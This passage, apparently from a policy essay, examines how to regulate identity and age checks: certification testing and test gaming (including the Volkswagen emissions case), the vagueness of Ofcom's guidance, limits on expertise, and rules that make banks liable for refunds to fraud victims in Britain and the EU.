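Once customers and supervisors accept a certificate, vendors design for the test behind it. They collect the masks listed in the test, train their software on them and tune it until it passes. Defending against attacks outside the list brings no commercial benefit until the list changes. The rule may still require only a result, but firms in effect have to pass one dated test, and vendors whose products pass have a reason to resist a harder test.

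A test programme can avoid some of this by changing some of its attacks each round. The laboratory could keep a core of old attacks, so that buyers can compare results over time, and reserve perhaps a third of the attempts for attacks that have appeared since the last round. It should not tell vendors in advance which new attacks it will use. This makes the test less predictable but also somewhat less fair, because one vendor may face a harder new attack than another did. Testing every product against the same new attacks in the same month would reduce the unfairness.

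Testers also need to examine the product as services use it, because a certificate for the strict setting is weak evidence of how well the product works on a site that chose a lenient one to avoid losing visitors. The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, told Ofcom that attacks with fake licences or game characters typically succeed only where a service has disabled or weakened important safeguards. Its members have an interest in blaming the services that buy their products, but the claim is plausible. Ofcom has told services to make sure that nobody changes important settings in a way that undermines a vendor's product.

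### Vagueness, gaming and expertise

Firms complain most about vagueness. The age-check company Yoti objected that Ofcom had provided no definitive list of methods, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti responds to Ofcom’s guidance on age checks for porn sites*. Yoti sells facial age estimation, so it would benefit from a closed list that included that method. But PC Gamer, which has no such interest, also pointed out in *UK regulators explain what highly effective age assurance* that a joint statement by Ofcom and the data protection regulator did not explain how to assess the criteria.

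Firms mostly kept to the listed methods, even though the list is open. The 19 pornography services in Ofcom's sample used only listed methods, except for one check based on the age of an account, which ran alongside a listed method. Some social media companies used an unlisted method, inferring age from users' behaviour. Ofcom told them to replace or supplement these systems unless they could show with reliable evidence that the systems were highly effective. Firms may therefore use an unlisted method, but they carry a heavier burden of proof if they do, much as they would under a safe harbour.

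Regulators' examples are still useful, because a small firm needs somewhere to start and most of the listed methods are probably reasonable choices. A regulator can limit how much firms copy the examples by dating each one and publishing the latest attack results beside it. Examples of methods that fail may be even more useful. Ofcom's warning against accepting still images of adults, for instance, was specific enough to follow and left firms free to use any better method.

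Gaming the test is a more serious problem, because a firm can pass while knowing that the real result is poor. American emissions rules limited what came out of a car's exhaust and largely left the engineering to the manufacturer. In the best-known case of gaming, Volkswagen installed software that recognised a laboratory test and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company later acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

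The legal scholar Cary Coglianese used the case in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017) to show how a firm can pass a test while defeating its purpose. A vendor of identity checks could do something similar by recognising a laboratory's devices and applying stricter settings to them, though there is no public evidence that any vendor has. A vendor could also partly defeat the test's purpose without deception, by preparing much more carefully for the listed attacks than for others.

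The Volkswagen case is also a good argument for outcome-based rules with better tests. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The equivalent of that road test for identity checks is an unannounced test of a live service. If the rule had prescribed a particular exhaust filter, compliance would have been easier to inspect, but nobody would have had much reason to measure what the filter achieved.

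Small firms may be unable to judge methods for themselves, because they can afford age checks but not an expert who can tell whether the checks work. Ofcom had estimated that each check would cost 5 to 30 pence, and the pornography services in its sample mostly paid near the bottom of that range. All but one of them relied exclusively on outside vendors for the checks, and Ofcom found that some services may not be examining their vendors closely enough.

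A regulator can deal with this by paying for tests centrally and publishing the results by product name and setting. If 500 small firms use the same five products, testing each product well once costs much less than having every firm do its own poor assessment. Each firm would still have to use the tested settings and watch for problems among its own customers, which is more realistic than expecting it to evaluate a neural network.

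Supervisors may lack expertise too. Peter May describes one such case in his work on New Zealand's leaky buildings. From the early 1990s, the country's building code required walls to keep water out but let builders decide how. Councils and private certifiers approved designs they were poorly equipped to assess, and many of the houses rotted. In 2009, the accounting firm PwC estimated the damage at about 42,000 homes and NZ$11.3 billion.

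Coglianese, Jennifer Nash and Todd Olmstead concluded in *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) that outcome-based rules depend on the regulator's ability to measure performance. A financial supervisor doesn't need to build that ability itself if it can call on an agency like BSI or ANSSI. If it can neither run a test nor commission one, a prescriptive rule with an early expiry date may well be safer, because compliance is easier to check.

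### Making the firm that chose the check pay

Lawmakers can also leave both the method and the test to firms and make them pay for the fraud that gets through. In the earlier invented example, a bank that bore 40 percent of fraud losses kept its old identity check. If its share rose above 50 percent, the better check would be worth buying, and officials would not need to know which check was better.

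Payments law already does this in part. If Ines gets into Marta's British account with a cloned voice and moves money without permission, the bank must normally refund Marta by the end of the next business day. Marta can lose up to £35 in some cases, and more only if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Under current EU law, a shop or its payment provider that refuses to support strong customer authentication must compensate the customer's bank for the resulting loss, which comes close to making whoever chose the weaker check pay for it.

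Refunds are harder to arrange when the customer sends the money. Suppose Ines uses an AI-generated face to open an account in Marta's name at Bank B. She then persuades a pensioner who banks with Bank A to send £10,000 to that account. The pensioner authorised the payment, so the ordinary refund rule does not apply.

Since 7 October 2024, British firms have had to reimburse most victims of such fraud when the money moves between British accounts over the Faster Payments system.

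| Feature | British rule |
|---|---|
| Maximum refund | £85,000 per claim |
| Normal deadline | Five business days, longer if the firm needs more information |
| Who pays | The sending firm, which recovers half from the receiving firm |
| Customer's share | Up to £100, but nothing for a customer whose vulnerability contributed to the fraud |
| Main exceptions | The customer's own fraud or gross negligence |

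Bank A would therefore refund the pensioner and recover £5,000 from Bank B. Bank B's payment matters most for identity proofing, because Bank B accepted the impostor. Under an earlier voluntary code, sending banks had carried nearly all of the cost, so a bank could open accounts carelessly and leave others to pay.

The regulator's first figures showed that victims got back £27 million, or 86 percent of the money lost in eligible cases, between October and December 2024. This is good evidence that victims receive refunds, but not that banks improved their checks. A bank can also reduce its losses by delaying payments or turning away customers it finds hard to verify, such as students and recent immigrants, and the fraud figures don't measure the harm to those people.

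An equal split also ignores how much each bank was at fault. Bank A pays half although it had nothing to do with Ines's identity check. Bank B would pay the same half even if it had checked a genuine customer perfectly and that customer later sold the account to a criminal. Charging each bank according to its fault would be fairer, but the banks would argue over every case, and the pensioner might wait much longer if the refund depended on the outcome.

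The EU is moving in the same direction more cautiously. Customers bore about 85 percent of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, according to the European Central Bank and the EBA. Under the planned Payment Services Regulation, a bank would have to refund a customer in full if a criminal posed as that bank and the customer promptly told both the police and the bank. Online platforms could have to repay banks if they knew about fraudulent content and did not remove it. The guaranteed refund would generally not apply if the criminal posed as the customer's daughter.

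Liability works best when losses are frequent and financial, because a bank can then learn from them within a year or two. It works poorly for rare, very large losses, which a small firm may be unable to pay. It also has little effect on firms that courts can't reach, as Ofcom's experience with overseas sites shows.

Some victims suffer harm that no payment rule covers. In the example, the pensioner gets the £10,000 back, but Marta has an account in her name that a criminal used for fraud. Bank B may have recorded her on a shared fraud database, and other banks may refuse her until she persuades them that she never opened the account. She has lost no money that anyone can reimburse, and she may not know which company's check failed.

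A regulator needs independent attack tests of identity checks before a service opens and regularly afterwards, even if no customer has claimed a refund. Waiting for losses to show whether the checks work would expose people to harm that money can't undo, such as when a stranger reads a patient's records, or a woman's former partner passes a phone company's check and learns her new address.
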